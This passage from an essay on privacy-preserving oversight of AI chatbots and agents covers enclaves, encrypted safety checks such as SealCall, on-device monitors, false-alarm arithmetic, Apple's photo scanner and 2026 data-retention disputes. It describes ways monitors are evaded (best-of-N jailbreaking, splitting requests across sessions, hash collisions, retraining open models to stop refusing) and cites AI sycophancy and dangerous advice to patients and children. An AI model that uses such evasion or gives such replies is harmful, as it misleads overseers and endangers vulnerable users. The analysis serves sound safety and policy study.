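The same approach could make aggregate audits easier to trust. If Anthropic ran its Clio tool in an enclave, outsiders could confirm that a research run used the minimum group sizes and privacy checks that safety runs turn off. They could also confirm which sample the tool analyzed, because the statement would include the sample's fingerprint. But they still wouldn't know whether Anthropic had left the worst conversations out of the sample. To rule that out, the enclaves that handle users' conversations would have to draw the sample.

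### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-documented system of this kind in everyday use is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly listed software can read it. Apple records the fingerprint of every release in a log, where any deletion would be noticed, and publishes the software within 90 days. It also gives researchers tools for running that software on a Mac.

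Apple left out the features that usually let a cloud company's staff see what a server is doing. Engineers can't log in remotely, even during an outage, and only measurements that Apple defined in advance can leave the machine. The server deletes each request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard for an attacker who controls one server to route a particular person's requests to it.

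On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. These servers use Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips instead of Apple's own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that phones will still trust only software that Apple has approved, and that Apple keeps a permanent, verifiable list of the Google hardware involved. For the most sensitive components, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one company's chip should not be enough to make a phone trust unapproved software. Google Cloud says the two companies built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

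Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the preview was still expanding and that Apple was keeping its own servers running alongside Google's. Apple promised an updated security guide later in the year.

Google's rival service, Private AI Compute, began with a more traditional kind of assurance. Google had an outside security firm, NCC Group, validate the design of the first release, and promised deeper independent verification over time. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of selected parts of the system, and the full report (NCC Group, 2025) notes limits in its coverage of some components. Such a review can be thorough, but users have to trust the reviewer and hope that Google has changed nothing important since. With Apple's system, other researchers can repeat the inspection whenever Apple publishes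 a new version.

But Apple's published material doesn't settle everything. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) studied the system before it expanded to Google's servers and found that Apple's devices used the published protocol with some deviations. At least one security check in Apple's published source code did not seem to be switched on. Apple publishes only part of that code, and outsiders can't rebuild the finished programs from it to confirm that they match. Researchers therefore have to work out what the compiled programs do, which is slow and difficult. Some of the results were reassuring, since the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests, as one would expect if the servers forget them.

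Not keeping conversations protects patients' privacy but makes a therapy chatbot harder to oversee. If a service built this way told a hundred patients to stop their medication, nobody at the company could look up the conversations afterwards, and no one could audit them in aggregate. A therapy company that copied the design could run a monitor inside the enclave to count dangerous replies and include that count among the few measurements that leave the server, but it would have to decide to do so before anything went wrong.

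### Zero-knowledge proofs and encrypted computation

Both of these methods replace trust in a chip with mathematics.

**A zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Suppose a toy company publishes a fingerprint h of a set of conversations and announces that an agreed checker, C, found n dangerous replies in them. The company then proves this statement:

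"I know a set of conversations w for which hash(w) = h and C(w) = n."

The regulator can check the proof without seeing w. If the statement is false, the company has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes. If the statement is true, the regulator learns nothing about the conversations except what the statement reveals.

That would be an excellent way to verify an audit, but the company would still see the conversations, because it needs them to construct the proof. The proof also doesn't show that w includes every conversation the regulator cares about, and constructing it for a large model takes an enormous amount of computing. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of a model's output as orders of magnitude slower, which is one reason to use enclaves instead.

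**Fully homomorphic encryption** hides the data from the company doing the work. The user encrypts a message x, and the company computes on the encrypted version without ever decrypting it. If F is the computation, the scheme guarantees that

Decrypt(Evaluate(F, Encrypt(x))) = F(x).

The company returns an encrypted answer that only the user can open. In principle, a chatbot could reply to the patient without its provider being able to read his message or the reply. But Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate from Zama, a company that develops this technology, that running an average-sized language model this way costs about $5,000 per word, or $300,000 for a 60-word reply. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an analysis by a security firm, says Apple chose enclaves because encrypted computation could not handle models of the size Apple wanted.

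| Method | Can the company read the conversation? | Can an outsider verify what ran? |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with attestation | No, if the hardware and software work as intended | Yes, if he trusts the chip's maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted computation | No | Not without an additional proof |

Encrypted computation is practical when the computation is small. A company can't yet run a whole chatbot this way, but it may be able to run a simple safety check.

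### SealCall

In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a check of this sort for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a calendar. In one example, an office agent may read internal prices but has instructions to send a customer only the public quotation. To judge whether an email breaks that rule, a safety auditor needs to know the instructions, the recipient, the content and where the content came from. An outside company doing the audit would therefore learn a lot of private business information, even from emails it blocked.

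Their system, SealCall, divides the work in two. A controller that the user trusts reads the instructions, the proposed action and the relevant history, and converts them into a list of numbers z. It encrypts the list and sends it to the auditor, whose server holds encrypted lists p₁ to p_K from known unsafe actions. The server computes how similar z is to each one and returns the encrypted results. Only the controller can decrypt them. It then takes the highest similarity,

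s = max(z · p₁, …, z · p_K),

and blocks the action if s reaches a set threshold. If the agent changes the email after the check, the controller requires a new one.

In 760 encrypted measurements, covering SealCall and some alternative detectors, every decision matched the one made without encryption. SealCall's encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds on average, about 9,000 times as long as the unencrypted calculation but still fast enough for an email. The average was 0.663 seconds including text preparation but not network delay. Each check sent and received a little under half a megabyte.

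The detection was much less impressive. Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed actions from public safety tests, of which 535 were unsafe. It achieved an F1 score of 0.840, where a perfect detector scores 1. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe actions that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. SealCall also blocked 11.2% of the safe actions. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, scored 0.913 on the same inputs, blocked fewer safe actions, and was faster on encrypted data, at 0.043 seconds per check.

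SealCall may have learned mainly which tools tend to be risky. When Luo and colleagues targeted a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, SealCall scored 0.812, while a classifier given only the tool's name scored 0.846.

Another test supports this suspicion. It used 80 situations in which the proposed action and the history stayed the same and only the user's authorization changed. For example, sending the same email to the same recipient might be permitted in one version and forbidden in the other. Each situation had a safe and an unsafe version, each worded two ways, so a detector had to make four decisions per situation. Neither SealCall nor any of the alternatives tested got all four right in any of the 80 situations.

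A check like this would probably have the same trouble with the toy owl's advice about secrets, and even perfect encryption would not correct the mistake.

The arrangement also requires trust in both the controller and the auditor. The controller sees everything in plain text, and a dishonest auditor's server could skip the agreed calculation and return a false score without the controller noticing. SealCall hides the conversation only from the auditor. If the therapy company runs the chatbot on its own ordinary servers, it can still read everything the patient writes. The design makes more sense for a hospital that runs its own model and wants an outside specialist to check it.

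### Why approved software can still fail a patient

Attestation can prove that a server is running the version of a chatbot that an independent laboratory approved, but this does not by itself establish that the chatbot is safe. For ordinary software, approval and attestation together can be a good argument for safety. If programmers wrote a rule that deletes each message after the reply, an expert can read the rule, and attestation can show that the same code is running on the server. The expert then has good evidence about what will happen to the patient's message.

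The argument fails for the model's replies because nobody can tell from its weights how it will respond. The laboratory can only test the model on sample conversations and judge the results. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 involves someone who has stopped taking psychiatric medication. A test of 500 random conversations has only a 22% chance of including at least one. The model could pass with a perfect score, then tell a patient that stopping his lithium shows how well he knows his own body. This could happen even if the fingerprint matched, the encryption held, and the server deleted the conversation as promised.

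Apple's system is a milder, real example. Dittmar and colleagues gave its model a personality test and found that it tended to agree with whatever the test proposed. For example, it agreed that it preferred to work in groups and also that it preferred to work alone. This is sycophancy, the kind of fault that plaintiffs blame for some suicides among ChatGPT users. The model ran inside one of the most carefully verified systems, but the researchers discovered the sycophancy only by asking the model questions. Apple offers no general chat interface to this model, so the researchers first had to turn off security protections on their own Macs.

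Attestation also covers only what goes into the fingerprint. If a therapy company stores its chatbot's standing instructions in a separate file, it could replace "encourage users to contact their doctor" with "keep users talking" without changing the fingerprint. Anyone who approves a chatbot should therefore insist that the fingerprint include its instructions and safety settings. But the fingerprint can't include the patient's messages, which also affect how the model behaves. After months of conversation, a model may treat the patient differently from a tester who had just opened the app.

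**Updates** raise the question of safety again, because even a trivial correction changes the fingerprint, and the new fingerprint doesn't show whether the change was trivial. If phones run only versions that a laboratory has tested, patients will keep using software with known faults while they wait for the tests. If phones run anything the company signs, the approval amounts to little more than the company's promise. A regulator that certifies a product faces the same choice.

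Under Apple's 90-day limit, a phone may use a new release for weeks before outsiders can inspect it, but Apple can't secretly remove that release from the log afterwards. This arrangement discourages deliberate cheating better than it protects the first users from an honest mistake.

Schnabl and colleagues record the model's fingerprint separately from the enclave software's, which would make updates easier to manage. A laboratory could see that a security fix had not changed the model and run a shorter test. A new model would need the full test again, including conversations with simulated patients in danger. The shorter test should also include some of these conversations, because a change in the surrounding software can alter what the model receives.

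### AI features in encrypted messaging

Suppose the same patient also texts his human therapist through an end-to-end encrypted app, and the app offers to summarize their messages with AI. The company that runs the summary is neither the sender nor the recipient. Knodel and colleagues make four recommendations for such features:

1. Companies should not use encrypted messages to train a model that other people share, because the model may repeat what it learned.
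2. They should process messages on the user's own device where possible. If the processing happens elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the messages without breaking the encryption, and the system should use them only to fulfill that user's requests.
3. A company should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the messages by default.
4. AI features should generally stay off until users choose them, and companies should consider how to get consent from everyone in a conversation.

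On this view, putting the model in an enclave does not satisfy the second recommendation. Enclaves depend on hardware with a shorter and worse record than the mathematical problems behind messaging apps' encryption, which experts have failed to crack for decades. Knodel and colleagues call hardware protection a substantial improvement over ordinary servers, but say that sending encrypted messages to Apple's cloud model still undermines the confidentiality that end-to-end encryption promises.

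Apple defends its design mostly on practical grounds. It says requests are end-to-end encrypted between the phone and the approved servers, but acknowledges that "complete end-to-end encryption is not an option" when a large model has to read the request. Another practical argument for enclaves is that a patient who can't get a summary from one may paste the whole conversation into an ordinary chatbot, which would be worse for him and his therapist.

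A defender of AI summaries could also argue that popular encrypted apps already depart from the strict definition of end-to-end encryption. Some fetch previews of web links, for example, which reveals the links to a third party. Knodel and colleagues answer that such features expose only small pieces of content, while an AI assistant may process a large share of the messages. They are right that calling both arrangements end-to-end encrypted would mislead people, but that doesn't make an enclave a bad choice for a patient and therapist who understand the difference and both agree to it.

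The second recommendation also restricts oversight. A monitor that looks for suicidal messages on a company's behalf does not fulfill the user's request. Under strict end-to-end encryption, outsiders must not learn even whether a message contains a particular word, so sending the company an alert or an exact count would break the guarantee. Knodel and colleagues compare this guarantee to differential privacy with ε = 0, where an overseer's alarms are no better than random.

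These limits don't apply in the same way when the patient writes directly to a chatbot, because Knodel and colleagues don't count the chatbot's provider as a third party. But for messages between the patient and his therapist, a monitor that keeps the strict guarantee has to run on one of their devices, so it has to be small enough to fit.

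## Monitors that run on the user's own device

A monitor on the user's own phone, toy, robot or computer can read a private conversation without sending it anywhere. How well it protects privacy depends on what it reads, what it may do when it finds something, and what it sends out. A toy's monitor might read only the toy's replies, or the child's questions too, or everything the microphone picks up. It might block a reply, substitute a safe one, show a warning or alert someone. Of these actions, only alerting someone elsewhere requires sending anything off the device, though the maker could also program the monitor to send back counts of what it finds or copies of conversations.

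### One exchange with a talking toy

Suppose a four-year-old girl finds dishwasher tablets under the sink and asks her talking toy bear whether the blue part tastes nice. The bear's language model runs in a data center, but its monitor runs on a chip inside the bear.

1. The bear turns the girl's speech into text and sends the text to the model.
2. The model takes the tablet for candy and replies that blue ones usually taste like berries.
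3. Before the speaker plays this, the monitor reads the question and the reply together and gives them a score of 0.93, where 0 means harmless and 1 means dangerous.
4. The designers set the monitor to step in above 0.8, so the bear drops the reply and plays a recorded one: "Let's ask a grown-up before we taste that."
5. The bear deletes the text and the score, and tells nobody.

The monitor has to read the girl's question along with the bear's reply, because the same reply would be fine if she had asked about ice cream. It also has to finish before the bear speaks, so there is a short delay while it waits for at least one full sentence of the reply.

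The monitor doesn't give anyone new access to the conversation, but the girl's question has still gone to the company that runs the model. To keep the conversation in the room, the maker would have to put the model inside the bear as well, and a model small enough to fit would probably give more bad replies. The bear also hasn't alerted her parents that she is holding a dishwasher tablet.

### Monitors in use in 2026

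Apple's Communication Safety, which is on by default for users under 18, checks pictures that people send each other rather than an AI system's replies. Software on the child's device examines photos and videos in Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime and several other places. If it detects nudity, it blurs the picture, shows a warning and offers ways to get help. If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 can view the picture only after the parent enters it. Older children can view it after confirming that they want to. Apple says it receives neither the picture nor any indication that nudity was detected.

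Apple (2025) extended the monitor to FaceTime video calls and shared photo albums, and Apple (2026) announced that the monitor would also block gore and violence. In a test version of the 2025 software, the FaceTime feature also appeared on adults' accounts, which TechRadar's *This new iOS 26 FaceTime privacy feature is proving divisive* suggested might be an oversight or a bug. Apple's guide for parents gives no error rates, so parents can't use it to learn how often the monitor blurs a beach photo or misses a nude one.

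Monitoring conversations requires a system that can judge text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a family of classifiers that anyone can download. They check whether a user's message or a model's reply falls under any of a list of hazards, such as violent crime, sexual content or suicide. In 2024 Meta compressed one of them to about 440 megabytes, small enough to run on an ordinary Android phone, and found that it did about as well as a version seven times larger.

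Such a classifier can miss harms outside its list of hazards, such as the toy owl's advice to keep a secret, which contains no violence, sex or self-harm. Small models are also generally worse than large ones at judging a reply in the context of the whole conversation.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a therapy chatbot has a monitor that looks for users in crisis, and one session in 10,000 involves a real crisis. The monitor catches 95% of the crises and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. That 1% may be generous, since SealCall, the encrypted checker for AI agents, wrongly blocked 11.2% of safe actions. A million sessions would turn out like this:

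| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crisis | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No crisis | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or 0.94%. With p, s and f standing, as before, for the true rate, the share of real cases caught and the share of harmless sessions wrongly flagged, the chance that an alert is real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

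Because p is so small, reducing f helps far more than increasing s. A monitor that caught all 100 crises would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 0.99%. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

Someone who talked to this chatbot once a day would set off three or four false alarms a year and, at the average rate, have a real crisis about once in 27 years. If the monitor responds by showing a crisis line's number, false alarms are a small annoyance and nobody else learns anything. If it calls a teenager's parents, each false alarm frightens them and reveals something the teenager said in confidence. After a few false alarms, they may ignore a real one. If it calls the police, a service with a million sessions a day would send officers to nearly 10,000 people daily who were not in crisis. A human reviewer could check the alerts first, but would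 have to open about 106 private sessions for each real crisis.

Let B be the average benefit of acting on a real alert and C the average harm of acting on a false one. Acting on every alert does more good than harm only if 95B is greater than 9,999C, or B is more than about 105 times C. A message on the user's own screen easily meets this condition because C is close to zero. Calling the police doesn't meet it just because a life is worth more than 105 unwelcome visits. B is much less than the value of a life, since many people in a real crisis would survive without a visit, and some visits would come too late or make things worse. C also has to include the harm to people who stop confiding in the chatbot once they hear about the visits.

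A company can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the monitor acts, but it will then miss more crises. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes this dilemma in child protection. It warns that without people to screen the reports, a threshold high enough to keep their number manageable would miss most of the serious cases.

Requiring a second monitor to confirm each alert works better if the two monitors make independent mistakes. If they did, and had the same error rates, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, two classifiers trained on similar examples would probably misclassify the same dark joke, so the improvement would be smaller.

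### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021, Apple announced a scanner that would look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos on an iPhone, if the owner used iCloud to store them. Nobody at the company would be able to see anything until the scanner had found about 30 matches.

The phone would turn each photo into a perceptual hash. Unlike the fingerprints that identify software, a perceptual hash usually stays the same when someone resizes a picture or saves it in another format. The phone would compare the hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Apple would add an image to the list only if child-protection organizations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Cryptography would keep the phone from learning the result. It would also keep Apple's servers from detecting any matches until there were enough of them. The servers would then reveal low-resolution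 copies and run a second, secret hash, and an Apple employee would look at the pictures before the company reported anyone.

The 30-match rule protects well against accidental matches but less well against deliberate attacks. Programmers extracted the hash function from existing iPhone software, and within 48 hours of its publication others had made pictures whose hashes matched those of unrelated images. Someone could use this method to send a victim harmless-looking pictures that set off the scanner. Apple's second hash and human reviewer might well have caught the trick, but the reviewer would have had to look at the victim's photos.

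Apple postponed the scanner and later abandoned it, according to a December 2022 post linked in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Apple kept the nudity monitor, which it had announced at the same time. As first announced, the monitor would have informed the parents of children under 13, but the current version prompts the child to message a parent instead.

### The case against scanning on devices

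Abelson and colleagues are 14 security researchers who examined Apple's plan and the general idea behind it, which they call client-side scanning. Their argument rests on four main premises:

1. The scanner works for someone other than the device's owner.
2. Whoever controls the scanner can widen what it looks for.
3. The owner cannot inspect it.
4. It searches everybody, without a warrant or any suspicion.

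They conclude that putting such scanners on everyone's devices would create a tool for mass surveillance, even if the first target were a terrible crime.

Antivirus software searches a computer's files to protect the owner, whereas Apple's scanner would have searched for evidence against the owner. A defender could reply that a toy's monitor or a nudity warning protects the person using the device. Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds regardless of whom the scanner notifies. In their example, a nudity detector that informs parents could reveal that a child is gay before the child has come out to them, so a monitor that reports to parents does not always serve the child's interests. Their argument is much weaker when the monitor notifies nobody, as with the bear, which gathered no evidence against the girl or her parents.

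The targets of a monitor on the user's device may change. A scanner for abuse images could just as easily look for photos of a protest. Abelson and colleagues cite Green Dam, software that China required on all PCs sold there from 2009. Promoters advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities.

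Apple's safeguard was the rule about two jurisdictions. Abelson and colleagues reply that governments can collude and that Apple has given in to governments before, for example by moving its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centers controlled by a state-owned company.

A better reply is that Apple can already change almost anything on an iPhone through an update, whether or not the phone has a scanner. That is true, but a government that wants a new scanner has to persuade or force a company to build one, probably in public, whereas adding entries to a secret list could take only a quiet order. The same reasoning favors monitors that cannot report anything, because somebody would have to build a reporting channel before the monitors could be used to report on users.

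The phone's owner can't check what the scanner looks for. Its targets have to stay secret because publishing abuse images is illegal and attackers can sometimes recover training images from a model. Criminals can still evade the scanner by experimenting on their own phones until a picture gets through. In one study that Abelson and colleagues cite, nearly invisible changes hid 99.9% of the images from detection.

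This premise need not apply to toys. A maker can publish the bear's whole monitor, because examples of bad advice about dishwasher tablets are legal and a four-year-old won't try to get around it. A chatbot for adults is a harder case, because publishing its monitor would let users see what it flags but also let someone planning an attack test and reword questions until none triggered it.

**Searching without suspicion.** Abelson and colleagues call client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". Anyone who agrees with Posner that a computer cannot invade privacy would say that interception happens only when a match leaves the phone. Even by that definition, false alarms will cause innocent people's messages to be intercepted. Europol has searched text with a list of about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues expect that such a list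 on everyone's phone would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers.

A monitor's alerts are also more likely to be correct when it is used only on people already under suspicion. If the police used the monitor from the crisis example only on suspects, and one suspect in ten was guilty, about 91% of its alerts would be correct instead of under 1%. Requiring a warrant would therefore reduce false alarms as well as protect people's rights.

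The argument is convincing against a scanner that reports to the authorities, but much weaker against a monitor that changes what the device it runs on does and then deletes what it read.

### The European proposal

The European Union has been debating such scanners since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that included scanning encrypted messages. Critics call the proposal Chat Control. Tsai's post quotes a report that in November 2025 the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages from its version.

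An interim regulation lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 3, 2028, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. The regulation excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

At least nine governments disagree with the European Parliament about what should replace the interim rules. The governments want companies to be able to look for both known and new abuse images, and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Parliament insists that companies monitor only specific users, and only with a judge's permission (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

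By June 2026, the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, which would probably have ruled out scanning on devices as well. But a leak published on December 1 showed that Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that, according to the German Bar Association, this could allow companies to scan messages on people's devices before encryption. Negotiators plan to finish on December 8, but Reuter considers this far from certain. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the proposal, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

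Scanning on the device would leave the encryption intact but defeat its purpose, because any alert to an outsider would break the strict guarantee that Knodel and colleagues describe.

The disagreement over known images and grooming is partly about false alarms. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organization, says the technology for matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. That is plausible, because accidental matches are rare. But there is no list of grooming messages to match against, so a classifier has to infer an adult's intent from friendly messages, and it will make many more mistakes. Supporters of scanning for both still have a serious argument, because detecting grooming might prevent abuse, whereas matching known images finds abuse that has already happened.

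In June 2026, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from sending nude images (South China Morning Post, *UK's Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months*, 2026). In September, the government announced legislation that would require companies to prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing such images. Child safety groups support it, while privacy experts warn of scanning (Stanciuc, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, 2026). A monitor can block a picture without reporting anyone, so the British plan could avoid the worst feature of Apple's scanner. It would still put a monitor on a great many phones, and a later government could try to widen its targets.

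### Watching the AI or watching the person

A reader of Tsai's blog remarked that Apple's nudity monitor is meant to keep children from receiving and sending nude pictures, while Chat Control is meant to catch adults who share abuse images. Similarly, a monitor for an AI system can watch the AI to correct it or watch the person to intervene with them.

A monitor can easily keep a household robot out of a closed bedroom without knowing who is inside. It needs only the robot's position and a map of the house to stop the robot at the door.

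To judge an AI's reply in a conversation, a monitor usually has to read what the person said. The bear's monitor had to read the girl's question about the tablet. To recognize that the owl's advice was dangerous, a monitor would have to understand that someone was hurting the child, which may be the most private thing she could say. We therefore can't tell which kind of monitor it is from what it reads.

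What the monitor does after reading a conversation can show whether it is controlling the AI or acting on the user. If it replaces the owl's advice with "tell a grown-up you trust" and deletes what it read, it has corrected the AI. If it records that the child may be a victim of abuse, or tells somebody, it has acted on the child's situation, perhaps rightly. When a man asks a chatbot to help him hurt someone, a monitor that makes the chatbot refuse is controlling the chatbot, while one that calls the police is acting against the man.

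Even a report about the AI's mistakes can reveal something about the user. Suppose each owl sends its maker a weekly count of blocked replies, sorted by type of hazard. An entry under "child abuse" records the owl's mistake, but anyone who can trace the count to a particular owl also learns what its owner was talking about.

A company that wants to watch only the AI should therefore build a monitor that can change the reply but cannot keep a record of the user or report on them. Such a monitor could block a dangerous reply, but it could not detect that someone like Sophie Rottenberg had spent months confiding in a chatbot instead of other people.

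### Updating and checking a silent monitor

If a monitor reports nothing to its maker, the maker doesn't find out about its mistakes. Apple's newest software lets a child who receives a nude picture report the sender, and the report sends the picture to Apple for review. But the option appears only after the monitor has detected nudity, so Apple can't learn from these reports what the monitor missed. To improve a monitor that reports nothing, a company has to rely on invented conversations and on volunteers, who may differ from the users in most danger.

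A monitor that runs on the device is easier for outsiders to test. A consumer group can buy the bear and try thousands of dangerous exchanges on it without the maker's permission or any child's data. If the monitor caught all of 3,000 dangerous replies, then by the 3/n rule its miss rate for replies of that kind would be below 1 in 1,000. When programmers extracted Apple's hash function, it was a setback for the scanner, but the same skills would help a laboratory examine a toy.

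The maker would then have to send out a corrected version, but updates can also introduce spyware. French and Dutch police took over Encrochat, a messaging app that drug dealers used, by getting its trusted update server to distribute a doctored version. Someone who controlled a toy's updates could turn its silent monitor into a listening device. Publishing every version in a permanent log, as Apple does for its cloud servers, would make such a change easier to discover.

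Some devices will get no updates. Abelson and colleagues note that many Android manufacturers stop patching phones they no longer sell. A stuffed bear can easily outlast the company that made it, and if it is passed on to another child, its monitor would keep making the same mistakes.

### Models that people run without a monitor

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. No provider receives the conversation, so it can stay private. The model also runs without a monitor unless the user installs one, and the user can remove it. Before release, the developer can test the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests. However, the developer cannot correct copies people have already downloaded, and users can retrain their copies to stop refusing.

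A monitor on the user's own device seems acceptable for an adult who wants privacy. The program he uses to run the model could include a monitor that shows a crisis line when he seems to be in danger. Like antivirus software, the monitor would serve him, and he could switch it off.

A company that builds an open-weight model into a toy bear chooses what goes into the toy, and the child can't change it. So a regulator could require the company to include a monitor, even if the model's developer never supplied one.

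Someone who wants help with a crime will remove the monitor, and Abelson and colleagues explain why a law could not easily prevent this. People can escape a scanner in one app by switching to another. A scanner in the operating system would be harder to avoid, but it could copy everything on the device, record passwords and turn on the microphone. A government would have to put that scanner on everyone's computer to reach the few people planning crimes, and those people could still run the model on an old machine without it.

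## Finding patterns across sessions without keeping the conversations

The monitor in the toy bear reads one exchange, acts on it and deletes it. That is enough for a question about a dishwasher tablet, but some harms do not appear in any single conversation. Suppose a widower starts talking to a chatbot for ten minutes every evening. Six months later he is talking for three hours a night and has stopped going to his grief group, though each conversation may look as kind and sensible as the first. Sophie Rottenberg's months of confiding in ChatGPT may have been a real example.

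Attackers cause the same difficulty deliberately by spreading their questions across conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* relays an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later one, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student might ask either question, but the two together may point to a cyberattack.

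To connect two sessions, a monitor has to keep something from the earlier one and link both to the same person or group. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behavior over time without retaining something. Whatever the system retains is private data that someone has to store.

### How little a monitor can remember

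The monitor may not have to store much. Suppose it scores each of the widower's days from 0 to 100 for signs that he relies on the chatbot instead of other people. Ordinary users average 30 and dependent users average 50, but everyone's score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20.

If the monitor judges each day separately and the company accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the threshold has to be about 77. A dependent user scores above that on only 9% of days. Over a month, he would probably exceed it at least once, but so would about a quarter of ordinary users.

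Averaging works much better. Over 30 days, the standard deviation of the average falls to 20/√30, or about 3.7. The company can then set the threshold at 38.5 with only a 1% chance of a false alarm for each ordinary user per month. This monitor would catch 99.9% of dependent users. It needs to store only a running total and the number of days, so the company doesn't have to keep anything the widower said.

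That calculation assumes that one day's score doesn't affect the next. But moods run in streaks, and if 30 days contain only as much information as eight independent ones, the monitor would catch about 69%. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that a model can score dependence sensibly.

Houze's attacker is harder to catch with a running total. A total of "suspicious" questions would flag every student on a security course, so the monitor has to record what the questions were about. A short note might be enough, but a note that someone asked about a particular bank's login system reveals most of what was private in the conversation. Even the widower's two numbers amount to a rough diagnosis. And as with Apple's cloud servers, the company has to decide beforehand what to count.

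### The dispute over retention in 2026

AI companies argued about this problem in 2026 because many of their business customers had zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider promises not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Customers usually have to ask for it. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs of developers' use for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, and it must approve a customer before it will exclude their content from those logs.

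On June 9, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps everything sent to and from these models for 30 days, even when a customer reaches them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Some misuse, including espionage and extortion campaigns, may show up only across many requests. The document gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work.

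Anthropic's staff could not normally read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one if, for example, an automated system had flagged it. A log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

Many customers could not accept these fairly strict rules. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what they told the company. Some handle privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, material that only certain people may see. The customers agreed that a person should check the flags, but wanted one of their own employees to do it. They would also have had to rewrite contracts and tell their own clients that another company was holding the data. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy would be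 unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

On August 19, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that mandatory retention conflicted with many organizations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Abridge, whose software writes up doctors' conversations with patients, was among the companies that helped shape the system.

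On September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. The Stack reported that customers still have to keep data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with zero data retention after all.

OpenAI had promised a technical white paper in September along with the first rollout. The rollout began on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective. The white paper is also out, and OpenAI's developer documentation now refers to one of its appendices. Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that customers could use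 it directly or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Thirty-day retention remains the default for Anthropic's most capable models, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list in *Covered Models* on November 9.

### How the two systems compare

Suppose a hospital uses OpenAI's models with Private Safety Processing and zero data retention:

1. A classifier checks each exchange as it happens.
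2. If the classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts it and writes it to the hospital's own cloud storage.
3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the hospital must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index that shows where to find it.
4. Automated systems examine related records together.
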